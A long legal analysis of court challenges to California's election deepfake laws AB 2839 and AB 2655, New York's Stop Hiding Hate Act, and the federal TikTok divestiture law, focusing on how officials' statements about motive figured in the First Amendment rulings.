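On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes political videos as "Mr. Reagan," posted a mock campaign advertisement on X and YouTube. He had cut together real clips of Vice President Kamala Harris, who had become the likely Democratic presidential candidate days earlier, and added an AI imitation of her voice. The imitated Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and thanks President Biden for exposing his senility in a debate. Kohls put "parody" in the title. Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video the same day without saying it was a parody, and his post drew more than 100 million views.

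Two days later Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an "ad" like that one "should be illegal," and that he would sign a bill "in a matter of weeks to make sure it is." On 17 September he signed two bills, AB 2655 and AB 2839. That day he also reposted his July comment, saying he had "just signed a bill" to make the video illegal in California. Kohls sued the same day. *Kohls v. Bonta* (Pollard, 2025) lists Exhibit A to the complaint as "Governor Newsom tweet."

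Members of the state Assembly introduced both bills in February 2024, before the video appeared. A month earlier, New Hampshire voters had received robocalls in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) opens with those calls and cites them as the kind of deception that moved the legislature to act. Newsom's July post can explain, at most, the changes legislators made in the bills' last weeks.

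### What the laws required

AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing, knowingly and with malice, an election message containing "materially deceptive" audio or images, meaning media digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would take them for an authentic record. "Malice" meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. The law covered fakes of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of election officials, elected officials and voting equipment that were reasonably likely to undermine confidence in an election result.

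The ban began 120 days before an election. It continued for 60 days afterward for all covered content except depictions of candidates. Candidates, campaign committees, election officials and anyone who had seen or heard the content could sue for damages and attorney's fees.

The ban exempted parody only if it carried a notice saying the creator had manipulated it for satire or parody. In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text. A notice that large would have covered the whole frame of Kohls's advertisement.

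AB 2655 required the largest platforms to block some deceptive content around elections, label other such content, and give Californians a way to report what the platforms had missed. Candidates and officials could ask a court to enforce these duties. Unlike AB 2839, AB 2655 exempted satire and parody unconditionally.

X, the video site Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also sued, and the court combined their suits with Kohls's. The state agreed in November 2024 to hold off enforcing AB 2655, and in August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck it down. He held that Section 230, a federal law, preempted (overrode) AB 2655, which made platforms answerable for users' videos. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to stop courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it bars states from imposing liability that conflicts with that protection.

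Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment, so he had no reason to ask why the legislature had passed it. To decide preemption, a court compares the duties in one statute with the protections in another, so Newsom's post about Kohls's video made no difference to the result.

### How AB 2839 fell

AB 2839 took effect when Newsom signed it, seven weeks before the presidential election. Mendez blocked most of it 15 days later. In his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024), he wrote that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel." He left in effect only the requirement that audio recordings include a spoken notice.

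The judge made the ruling permanent on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He found three kinds of discrimination in the statute's text. The law was content-based because it singled out speech about candidates, officials and voting. It discriminated by viewpoint because it penalized fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. As examples, the challengers cited internet memes, including an altered picture of Donald Trump praying, which was legal, and one of Harris in a communist uniform, which was not. The law also treated speakers differently. Candidates could publish fakes of themselves with a short label, and broadcasters could write the disclaimer in their own words, but satirists had to use the state's wording.

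California did not dispute that AB 2839 was content-based or that strict scrutiny applied. A legislative committee had predicted as much before the bill passed. The state's lawyers argued that most of what the law covered was defamation or fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez answered that both have limits that AB 2839 lacked. In a defamation suit, the person harmed sues, and fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely," and it allowed people who had not been harmed to sue.

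Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, citing the New Hampshire robocalls and research on how deepfakes affect voters, and he called the law "well intentioned." The law failed because the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would not work. The state could have banned only lies about when, where and how to vote, let only injured candidates sue, or paid for public education about deepfakes.

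Mendez's answer to the state's best evidence is less convincing. California's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky," meaning they keep influencing people who have learned they are fake, so debunking them comes too late. Mendez replied that crowd-written corrections on X and its chatbot, Grok, were already flagging false posts on a large scale. That shows corrections can reach many people, but the expert's point was that they don't undo the damage. Still, under strict scrutiny the state has to prove that the alternatives would fail, and any doubt counts against it.

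California also invoked *Moody v. NetChoice* and asked Mendez to weigh the law's lawful applications against its unlawful ones. He declined, relying on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks. He reasoned that if a law's text discriminates by viewpoint, every application of it does too, so there is nothing to weigh. Kohls therefore avoided this analysis without any finding of a hostile motive, while the companies suing Florida have such a finding from Judge Hinkle and must still go through the law's applications one by one.

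### What the governor's posts did in court

Mendez's 2024 order describes Newsom's July post only in its background section, citing Kohls's complaint. His 2025 opinion does not mention the post.

The challengers made more of the governor's post, but they based their legal argument about viewpoint on the statute's words. Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025) has a heading stating that the Harris video "catalyzes" the law's passage, and its statement of facts describes both of Newsom's posts. As evidence that California meant to favor some speakers over others, however, the lawyers quoted the legislature, which had lamented the decline of "traditional media outlets serving as gatekeepers of information." The state's lawyers discussed Kohls's video in their own brief but did not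 mention what the governor had written about it.

The posts could have helped establish standing, the requirement that a person who sues has something at stake. Someone who challenges a law before anybody has enforced it must show a credible threat of enforcement. A governor's announcement that he has just made the plaintiff's video illegal is very strong evidence of that threat, though Newsom wasn't a defendant and would not have brought an enforcement case himself. The state never contested standing, so Mendez resolved the issue in one sentence. The state's lawyers would have struggled to contest it because they had already argued that a voter who came across the video could have thought it real.

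One plaintiff's evidence did depend on a post by Newsom. Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who blogs about politics, discovered the Harris video through his 17 September announcement of the law. She wanted to share the video but held back because of that law. Her account is direct evidence of chilled speech, the harm that judges worry about most when a law regulates what people say. Mendez had already found such harm in Kohls's own case and did not discuss hers.

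The posts may have mattered most because they made the state's main defense harder to argue. The state claimed that AB 2839 left nearly all parody alone, because no reasonable person takes a joke for an authentic record. The California Attorney General's brief gave the examples of a *Saturday Night Live* sketch and Trump's face on Superman's body. But the governor had named a parody that he said the law would ban. At oral argument in August 2025, the state's lawyer took no position when asked whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video. The lawyer could not have said yes without conceding that the law reached satire, or no without contradicting the governor.

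Mendez treated the lawyer's silence as evidence that the law was vague. If the state could not say whether the law covered the video that had started the lawsuit, he reasoned, no one else could be expected to follow it. He also found the phrase "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate unclear. A satirical video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and put off everyone else, so whether it did harm would depend on who was watching. He did not mention that the governor had been certain about the Harris video eleven months earlier, though the contrast would have supported his point.

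### Whether the laws would have fallen anyway

Both laws would almost certainly have been struck down without the posts. Section 230 preempted AB 2655 regardless of the law's purpose. The text of AB 2839 triggered strict scrutiny, as both sides agreed, and under *Reed*, Mendez did not need to look beyond that text to apply it. The law failed strict scrutiny because narrower alternatives existed.

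If California had instead written a neutral law, such as one requiring a small label on any AI imitation of a real person's voice, whatever the voice says, challengers would need evidence of a bad purpose to get strict scrutiny. Newsom's posts would be the obvious first evidence. In them, a Democratic governor reacted to a video that mocked his party's candidate and gave no other example of what he wanted to ban.

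That evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Newsom objected to the manipulated voice and said nothing about the video's opinion of Harris. The state could also show that its concern crossed party lines, since its brief listed faked images of Trump under arrest and faked images of Trump embracing Dr. Anthony Fauci that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had posted. A judge who presumes good faith would probably read the July post as a complaint about voice manipulation. Florida's lawyers had much less room to make a similar argument because the state's officials had named the ideology they opposed.

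The bill's drafting history is more awkward for California. According to the Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute brief, an early version of AB 2839 exempted satire and parody, and the Senate struck the exemption after Newsom's post. The final law protected parody only if it carried the notice. The order of events does not prove that the post caused the change. Senators might have worried that people would pass off real deceptions as jokes. They might also have been thinking of Musk, since a label inside the video would have stayed on it when he shared it. The state later defended the rule on that ground. Legislative privilege would probably have stopped the challengers from asking senators about their reasons. Mendez does not mention the deleted exemption in either opinion.

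### Hawaii's rejected exemption

Hawaii passed a similar law in 2024. Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive digitally altered media about candidates during election years, unless the media carried a disclaimer. Legislators considered and rejected an exemption for parody. The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident sued, and in January 2026 a federal judge struck the Act down.

A legislature's rejection of an exemption is stronger evidence of a law's purpose than a governor's post. The post is one politician's statement, while the legislature as a body chose to enact the version without the exemption. The rejection is also evidence of what the law means, which even *O'Brien* lets judges consider. If the legislature refused to exempt parody, the law probably covers it. Once a judge reads it that way, the law burdens political satire by its own terms, and the challenger doesn't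 have to prove that anyone disliked the satirists.

The inference can fail because legislators sometimes reject an amendment when they think the bill already does what it asks. Hawaii's legislators could have believed that no reasonable viewer mistakes satire for fact, as California's lawyers argued about AB 2839. Even then, the state has to defend a law that doesn't clearly protect satirists, though its legislators had a chance to add that protection.

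California's legislators avoided this problem in AB 2655 by keeping its parody exemption, and a court struck down that law for an unrelated reason. In AB 2839, they replaced the exemption with a required notice, which Mendez said "would kill the joke."

### The appeal

California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, including Hawaii. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. The trial court's docket, as Pollard lists it, was last updated on 1 June 2026 and still showed the case as ongoing.

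Until the appeals court rules, Mendez's decision protects fewer people than its wording suggests. His 2024 order stopped state officials from enforcing nearly all of AB 2839 against anyone. The permanent injunction that replaced it covers only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. Two months before he issued the injunction, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges generally may not block a measure for people who have not sued. The injunction also binds only state officials and those acting with them, but AB 2839 lets any viewer sue. If a viewer sued another satirist, the satirist could cite Mendez's reasoning, but a different judge would not have to follow it.

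## New York's content moderation disclosure law: the sponsors' letter about Elon Musk

On 9 September 2024, eight days before Newsom signed California's deepfake bills, two New York legislators refused to discuss changes to their content moderation disclosure bill with Elon Musk's company, X. They gave Musk's posts as a reason, and their examples included his repost of the Harris parody. X later sued over the resulting law and offered the refusal as proof of viewpoint discrimination. A federal judge dismissed the suit in August 2026.

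### What the law requires

The Stop Hiding Hate Act, printed as the New York State Senate's *S. 895--B* (2023), applies to companies with at least $100 million in annual gross revenue that run social media platforms with users in New York. A service counts as a platform if connecting people socially is a substantial part of what it does and users can create profiles, list their connections and post content for others to see. The Act exempts services limited to direct messages, shopping or customer reviews.

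Covered companies must post their terms of service. They must also explain how users can flag a post, how quickly they promise to respond, and what they may do to a post or its author. Twice a year they must send a report to the state attorney general, who publishes it in a searchable online database.

X objected mainly to the reports. Each company must state whether its terms of service define five categories of content, and supply any definitions. The categories are racism and hate speech, extremism and radicalization, misinformation and disinformation, harassment, and foreign interference in politics. The company must describe any policies it has on those subjects and how its software and human reviewers enforce its rules. If it flags posts in any of these categories, it must report how many it flagged, how many it acted on, how often people viewed and shared them, and how often users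 appealed. It must also break down the figures, for example by whether an employee, a program or a user did the flagging.

The Act does not define hate speech or any of the other categories, and it does not require companies to remove anything. A company with no policy on extremism can report that it has none. Companies that miss a deadline, or materially omit or misrepresent required information, face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. Only the attorney general can sue, and a company that fixes the problem within 30 days of notice pays no penalty.

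### The sponsors' letter

State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal and Assemblymember Grace Lee, both Manhattan Democrats, sponsored the bill and wrote it with the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. In *Letter to X Rejecting Their Meeting Request*, Hoylman-Sigal and Lee (2024) told X's representative that they had to refuse a meeting because of the "disturbing record" of X and particularly Musk, which they said threatened "the foundations of our democracy."

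The sponsors wrote that in the first few months after Musk bought Twitter, as X was then called, posts with racial slurs had risen by more than 200 percent and posts with transphobic slurs by 62 percent. They accused Musk of using the platform to promote transphobic, antisemitic and anti-immigrant ideologies. They also cited a count of at least 50 posts that year in which he spread debunked claims about US elections.

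This part of the letter was good evidence for X, because the Supreme Court held in *Matal v. Tam* (2017) that the First Amendment protects opinions even when they demean people because of their race or religion. But Hoylman-Sigal and Lee gave a neutral reason for the bill in the same letter. They wrote that users have a right to know what platforms do about hate speech and misinformation so that they can decide which ones to use. They added that the bill banned no speech and that X was "by no means the only platform" it would regulate.

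The sponsors' later statements are less consistent. Two days after the governor signed the bill, Hoylman-Sigal (2024) said in *Governor Hochul Signs “Stop Hiding Hate” Act* that the letter had noted the sponsors' belief that X did not want to meet in good faith. That would be an ordinary reason to turn down a meeting, but the letter does not give it. In the same press release, Lee said the law would make companies outline "the steps they are taking to eliminate hate." That remark might help a challenger more than the attacks on Musk, because it suggests that the reports were meant to push companies into removing lawful posts.

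On 17 June 2025, the day X sued, Hoylman-Sigal and Lee (2025) called social media companies, including X, "cesspools of hate speech" in their *Statement on Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Challenging Their “Stop Hiding Hate” Act*. They also attributed a rise in political violence and threats to hate speech and disinformation from Trump and Musk, but they described the Act as a set of disclosures to help consumers choose between platforms.

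### After the vote and before the signature

Hoylman-Sigal and Lee wrote their letter after the legislature passed the bill, about midway between the final vote and the governor's signature. FastDemocracy's bill record, *Requires disclosure of certain social media terms of service*, shows that the Senate passed the bill on 3 June 2024 and the Assembly on 6 June. The bill reached Governor Kathy Hochul on 12 December, and she signed it on 21 December.

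That timing makes the letter weaker evidence of why the legislature acted. Nobody could have read it before voting, and courts give little weight to what lawmakers say about a bill after passing it. The bill had won 47 votes in the 63-seat Senate, some of them from Republicans, and had won the same number a year earlier before stalling in the Assembly. The letter also can't explain the five categories, because the sponsors modeled their bill on a California law, AB 587, which Newsom signed in September 2022, the month before Musk bought Twitter.

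X's best reply is that the bill could still have changed. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year, and sponsors take part in those negotiations. By refusing to talk to X because of Musk's opinions, the sponsors may have denied the company a chance to soften the reporting duties. The New York State Senate's *Terms of service report* (2025) shows that those duties entered the state's code as the legislature had passed them. Still, X would have had trouble basing a constitutional claim on the refusal itself, because the Supreme Court held in 1984, in a dispute over who could speak for college faculty in Minnesota, that officials have no constitutional duty to listen. X was also free to take its objections to the governor.

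### California's version of the law

The sponsors' letter to X did not mention that the Ninth Circuit had ruled five days earlier against AB 587, the law they had used as their model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had filed a brief against AB 587, dates that decision, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, to 4 September 2024.

AB 587 required similar reports on hate speech, extremism, disinformation and harassment. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a platform's moderation policies may be commercial speech, which gets less protection than other speech. But it held that a company's opinions about those policies and reasons for them are "different in character and kind." California was in effect making companies take positions on contested subjects by requiring them to describe their practices in the state's terms. For instance, a report might reveal whether a company considers a post quoting campus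 protesters to be hate speech.

The judges therefore refused to apply Zauderer review, the lenient test for factual business disclosures. They applied strict scrutiny, which AB 587 probably failed because California could have informed consumers by requiring less disclosure. For example, it could have required companies to disclose whether they moderated a category of content without having to define it. This reasoning depends on what the reports would reveal, so it would apply equally to a law whose sponsors had never criticized anyone.

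California then settled. According to Justia's *X Alleges New York’s “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech*, the settlement included a permanent injunction against the reporting provisions, and in March 2025 a federal trial court ruled that California's law violated the First Amendment. X told the New York court that the Stop Hiding Hate Act's reporting provisions were "a carbon copy" of California's. The day X sued, Hoylman-Sigal and Lee said that courts had upheld similar laws in other states, but they did not name any.

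### Disclosing a policy and disclosing an opinion

Federal judges in New York are bound by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, not the Ninth Circuit. The Second Circuit considered the same problem in *Volokh v. James* (2025) while X's suit was pending. That case concerned an earlier state law, the Hateful Conduct Law, which the legislature passed after a gunman murdered ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022 and streamed the attack online. The law required platforms to give users a way to report "hateful conduct" and to publish a policy on how they would handle the reports. Its definition covered posts that "vilify" or "humiliate" a group, most of which the First Amendment protects. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs a legal blog, sued along with the video site Rumble and its subsidiary Locals, and a trial judge blocked the law in February 2023.

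Judge Beth Robinson, writing for two of the three appeals judges, thought the outcome depended on what the published policy had to contain. If platforms only had to publish whatever policy they had, Zauderer review would apply and the law would be upheld. Moderation policies may be controversial, she wrote, but "the fact that they are what they are is not." She compared such a rule to the calorie counts that chain restaurants in New York City must post. But if platforms had to build their policies around the state's definition of hateful conduct, they would be taking a position in a political argument on the state's terms, and the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny. Robinson likened such a law to AB 587 and relied on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

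She also considered what legislators had said the law was for, though not as evidence of hostility. They wanted to prevent another attack like the one in Buffalo, and she observed that merely requiring platforms to publish a policy, whatever it said, would do little to achieve that. This made it harder to adopt that reading, which would have saved the law, because judges try not to interpret a statute in a way that defeats its purpose. The legislators' remarks did help the state on another point. They had described the bill mainly as a way to make platforms accept reports of hate speech, so she concluded that they would want that duty to survive even if the policy requirement was struck down.

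The Second Circuit majority asked New York's highest court what the law required. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because he saw only one possible reading, and he called the statute "about as constitutional as dukedoms." In June 2026 the state court adopted a narrow interpretation, 4–3. Mann and Polster (2026) explain in *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct* that a platform can now comply by offering a general complaint button and announcing that it removes nothing. They doubt that many legislators intended this, and they expect the Second Circuit, which has the case again, to let the law take effect.

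### Cronan's dismissal

X tried to use *Volokh* against the Stop Hiding Hate Act. In a brief described in MLex's *X Corp. defends legal challenge to New York content-moderation law* (2025), the company argued that New York's law matched AB 587 in every way that mattered, and that the Second Circuit had endorsed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. The argument was serious because the rule that Robinson thought safe set no requirements for the scope or content of a platform's policy, while the Stop Hiding Hate Act makes companies answer questions about five subjects chosen by the state.

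Judge John Cronan of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed the case on 26 August 2026 (Stempel, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech*, Reuters, 2026). He applied Zauderer review, which presupposes that a platform's account of its rules is commercial speech because it informs people about a service they might use. X had called the required material "highly sensitive and controversial speech," but Cronan considered it "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the company's moderation policies. The state therefore only had to show that the reports were reasonably related to a legitimate interest, and he found that they helped people make informed choices about using social media.

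Cronan also observed that businesses "always exercise their discretion, judgment, and opinions" when they make decisions. This bears on his main disagreement with the Ninth Circuit. Suppose a company reports that it flagged 40,000 posts as extremist in six months. The figure is a fact about what the company did, and an auditor could check it against the company's records. But it also reveals something about what the company thinks extremism is, because a person or program classified each post as extremist.

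The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because such a report reveals a company's opinions. Cronan's approach is easier to apply, since nearly every fact about a business reflects someone's judgment, and a rule protecting all such facts would let the state require little disclosure. The comparison with calorie counts is imperfect, though, because two platforms could honestly count very different numbers of extremist posts in the same material and would not necessarily agree the way two laboratories should when measuring the calories in a sandwich.

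### Why the letter did not save X's case

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so New York could not win by denying that the sponsors meant what they wrote about Musk. Although X had the letter, its claim failed as a matter of law before either side had gathered evidence.

The New York court dismissed the case under the lenient Zauderer test despite hostile remarks by two sponsors. A judge who thought the letter could make the whole Act viewpoint-based would have had to apply strict scrutiny and could hardly have dismissed the case under Zauderer. Judge Hinkle took the stricter approach to Florida's disclosure rules in 2021.

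The difference probably arises because courts applying *Zauderer* examine the disclosure itself, so a sponsor's reasons for wanting it matter much less. The Second Circuit had made a similar distinction in *CompassCare v. Hochul*, an earlier 2025 case about New York's requirement that employee handbooks include a notice about a law against discrimination over workers' reproductive decisions. The judges wrote that the policy behind that law might be controversial but that the law's existence and contents were not. By the same reasoning, the sponsors' contempt for Musk may help explain why X has to file reports, but X doesn't have to express that contempt in the reports.

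In the letter, Hoylman-Sigal and Lee also told X that users should be able to make an informed choice between platforms. New York won the case because Cronan accepted that interest. The state did not have to invent it for the lawsuit, as Wilbur Ross appeared to have done with the Voting Rights Act in the census case.

The sponsors' remarks could matter again if New York enforced the Act only against X. The attorney general decides whether a report "materially omits or misrepresents" something, which leaves room for selective enforcement. A company can bring a retaliation claim against an official who punishes it for its owner's opinions, but Hoylman-Sigal and Lee do not enforce the Act, so X would need evidence of the attorney general's own motives.

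X normally had 30 days after a final judgment to appeal. No news outlet appears to have reported an appeal as of early December 2026. If X did appeal, the Second Circuit would have to decide how *Volokh* applies to a law that names the subjects a company must report on but lets the company define them.

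## The TikTok law: one named company and several purposes

New York's sponsors attacked one company in a letter, but the law they wrote covers every large platform. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Congress passed in April 2024, names ByteDance, the China-based parent of the video app TikTok. It would shut TikTok out of the United States unless ByteDance sold it. Some of the law's supporters had complained publicly about the videos people saw on the app. TikTok still lost its court challenge, before three appeals judges in December 2024 and before all nine Supreme Court justices the following month.

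### A ban with a way out

The Act forbids other companies, such as app stores and web hosts, to distribute, maintain or update an app controlled by a "foreign adversary", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It does not restrict what TikTok may show. Congress listed TikTok and ByteDance by name and set the ban to apply to their apps after 270 days, on 19 January 2025. The president may add other apps on which more than a million people a month share content, after a public notice and a report to Congress on the danger. Apps that exist mainly for reviews of products, businesses or travel are exempt from that procedure.

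ByteDance could lift the ban by selling TikTok, even after the deadline. The president would have to find that the sale ended Chinese control and ruled out both cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm that recommends videos and any agreement to share data.

The government's two reasons for the law match those last two conditions. TikTok collected data on its 170 million American users' devices, locations, viewing habits and, with permission, phone contacts. Chinese law can compel a company to hand such data to the state, and officials feared that China would use it to track federal employees or blackmail people. They also feared that China would secretly use the algorithm to change what Americans saw. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had done this in the United States. It relied on evidence that ByteDance had censored content elsewhere at China's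 demand.

### What the law's supporters said

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), gave both reasons in its first paragraph: foreign adversaries could use such apps to gather data and to "push misinformation, disinformation, and propaganda on the American public." The Washington Times (2024) reported that the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, called TikTok a "valuable propaganda tool" for the Chinese Communist Party and immediately went on to discuss its data collection.

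Other members objected to particular videos. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who introduced the bill, argued in a November 2023 essay that TikTok was part of the reason young Americans sympathized with Hamas. Senator Mitt Romney said in May 2024, after President Biden had signed the law, that the number of posts about Palestinians on TikTok was one reason the law had support in Congress.

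The committee was worried about who chose the videos, which is arguably different from disliking the videos' content. Gallagher and Romney were talking about opinions, many of them posted by Americans. Their remarks are therefore much closer to evidence of viewpoint discrimination, although Romney made his too late to influence any votes.

TikTok, ByteDance and several groups of users sued, arguing that remarks like these revealed the law's real purpose and that the text confirmed it. They said the offer of a sale was a sham because ByteDance could not complete one in 270 days. They also argued that the exemption for review apps was so wide that the president would probably never use his power against anyone else. Congress, they added, had written no findings into the statute to explain why it had singled out one company. TikTok's lawyers concluded that Congress had "purpose-built the Act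 to ban TikTok because it objects to TikTok's content."

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

Challenges to the Act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which rejected all of them on 6 December 2024. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing in the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), dismissed the members' remarks as "stray comments" and cited *O'Brien*. He thought the Act itself was the best evidence of what Congress wanted. Under the Act, a new owner could show the same videos as before, and Americans could keep watching and posting as much Chinese propaganda as they liked, so a legislature that wanted to suppress those videos would gain little from it.

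Ginsburg found no hidden purpose in the rest of the text either. He thought 270 days was a substantial time to arrange a sale, and a late sale would still lift the ban. Because Congress could have legislated about TikTok alone, he refused to count the imperfect procedure for other apps against the law. He also concluded that Congress did not have to make written findings. Its members had received classified briefings, knew about TikTok's proposals for protecting data, and had heard from a great many users after the app urged them to call.

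Ginsburg had more difficulty with the government's own explanation than with anything a member of Congress had said. Under *Reed*, a law's justification matters even when its text is neutral, and the government's lawyers had named Taiwan as a subject on which China might skew TikTok's feed. Ginsburg did not decide whether that made the law content-based. He assumed that strict scrutiny applied, a test few laws survive, and held that the law met it.

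Deference explains much of that result. TikTok had offered the government a security agreement under which the software company Oracle would inspect its code and officials could, in some circumstances, shut the app down. After two years of negotiations, officials concluded that they could neither monitor the arrangement nor trust ByteDance to honor it. Ginsburg would not second-guess their judgment on national security. In the California deepfake case, Judge Mendez resolved doubts about less restrictive alternatives against the state, as strict scrutiny normally requires, whereas Ginsburg resolved them in the government's favor. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, called the ruling "troubling" and thought it showed how flexible judges' attitudes to censorship are.

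Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that Congress worried about secret manipulation in any direction. China might even promote anti-Chinese videos, for instance to create an excuse for acting against the United States. He added that Congress had restricted foreign control of radio since 1912. He distinguished *Moody v. NetChoice*, the social media case, because Florida and Texas had wanted to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms and had no separate interest unrelated to speech, as Congress did in protecting data.

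### The Supreme Court's shorter route

The Supreme Court agreed on 18 December to hear *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), heard argument on 10 January 2025 and ruled on 17 January, two days before the deadline. Its unsigned opinion avoids several of the questions the appeals court had considered.

The Court first considered whether the First Amendment applied at all. An order to sell a company is not obviously a restriction on speech, and the challengers cited no case in which the Court had treated one that way. But the government did not dispute that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible, so in practice the law would work as a ban and burden the speech of 170 million people. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor concluded that it did, because choosing which videos to present is expression under *Moody* and the law plainly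 burdened that choice.

The justices then read the text and found it neutral as to content. The ban depended on who controlled the app, and TikTok could not have escaped it by showing different videos. The exemption for review apps seems to distinguish apps by subject matter, but it affects only apps the president might later add to the law's coverage. The challengers contested the law as it applied to TikTok, so the Court did not rule on the exemption.

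A law with neutral text can still have a forbidden purpose, so the Court turned to the government's justification. At this point it considered only the concern about data collection, which it called "decidedly content agnostic." Keeping users' phone contacts away from China has nothing to do with what anyone posts, just as New York's wish to limit noise in Central Park was unrelated to the songs.

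TikTok also invoked the warning in *Turner*, the cable television case, about laws that favor some speakers over others. The justices answered with another part of the same opinion, which says a legislature may treat a speaker differently because of "some special characteristic." For TikTok, that characteristic was the combination of its scale, the sensitivity of its data and its exposure to Chinese control.

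That left intermediate scrutiny, which the law passed easily. The government had not shown that China had taken American users' data from ByteDance, but Congress could act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence that it might. Congress did not have to regulate every app that gathers as much data as TikTok. Under this test, the Court also had no reason to compare the ban with TikTok's preferred security agreement.

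### One acceptable purpose and one contested one

The government's other reason for the law was Chinese control of the algorithm. TikTok argued that this reason was based on content and tainted the whole law, because Congress would not have passed it out of concern for data alone. The Court knew of no precedent on how strictly to review a federal statute with one content-neutral justification and one content-based one. It declined to set a standard or to decide whether the algorithm reason was content-based. It applied the test the challengers had proposed and found that the record "adequately supports the conclusion" that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concern alone.

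Before the ruling, the legal blog Balkinization (2025) predicted that the Court would uphold the law on this basis. The government had not asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold it on this basis, as Srinivasan noted in December.

Kagan had proposed the same question in her 1996 article. The question resembles the defense in *Mt. Healthy*, except that the school board there had to prove it would have declined to rehire the teacher anyway. The *TikTok* opinion does not assign the burden to either side, and its phrase "adequately supports" suggests the government needs less than proof.

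The evidence was thinner than the Court's confident tone implies. The Court relied on the House committee's report, which "focuses overwhelmingly" on data, on the fact that no legislator disputed the data risk, and on the large majorities in both chambers. Most of the report does concern data, but it also lists several warnings about influence, including a 2022 remark by the director of the CIA that China could shape what appears on TikTok. The Senate's vote of 79 to 18 was on a package that included military aid for Ukraine and Israel, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of TikTok. The House's vote of 352 to 65 is better evidence because it was on the TikTok bill alone. Legislators who did not dispute the data risk may still not have thought it serious enough to justify a ban.

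The law's text also gives reason to doubt the data purpose. The president's power covers only apps on which people share content with one another, although a weather or shopping app can collect a great deal of data. The Court replied that a legislature may deal with part of a problem. It had a better answer when the challengers asked why a law about data would forbid the new owner to cooperate with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. The government had explained that ByteDance trained the algorithm on American users' data and had refused to stop sending that data to China, so the data would keep going there as long as the cooperation continued.

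The Court never mentioned the complaints about Hamas or Palestinians. Under its reasoning, it did not need to, because a legislator's bad reason does not affect the outcome if Congress would have passed the law for a good one. The Court added that it was "especially wary of parsing Congress's motives" behind an Act with such strong bipartisan support.

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted to uphold the law but did not join the opinion. He was glad that the Court had not endorsed the government's worry about hidden manipulation of content, because he thought that description could fit what any editor does. He reasoned that newspapers do not explain why they choose their stories, and that Americans may choose theirs together with a foreign adversary. He had "serious reservations" about whether the law was content-neutral. He voted to uphold it because he considered the danger to data compelling, particularly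 for people who had never used TikTok but whose details were in a user's contact list, and because the government had spent years trying alternatives. He also complained that the justices had only two weeks to decide the case.

The law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) recounts that TikTok went offline that weekend and came back almost immediately. On his first day in office, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He had tried to ban the app himself in 2020, and the Court had cited his order as part of the evidence of danger.

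### Laws that punish by name

TikTok also argued that the law was a bill of attainder, a claim for which the members' motives should have mattered more. The Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass bills of attainder, and courts may consider motive in these cases despite the *O'Brien* rule against it. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down under this ban a law that cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom a congressman had accused of subversion. But naming someone is not enough to make a law a bill of attainder. In 1977 the Court upheld a law that took custody of Richard Nixon's presidential papers and tapes, reasoning that he was "a legitimate class of one."

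A law is a bill of attainder only if it singles someone out and punishes them. The Act singled out TikTok, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether it also punished the company. Courts ask whether the burden resembles punishments that legislatures have imposed in the past, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish.

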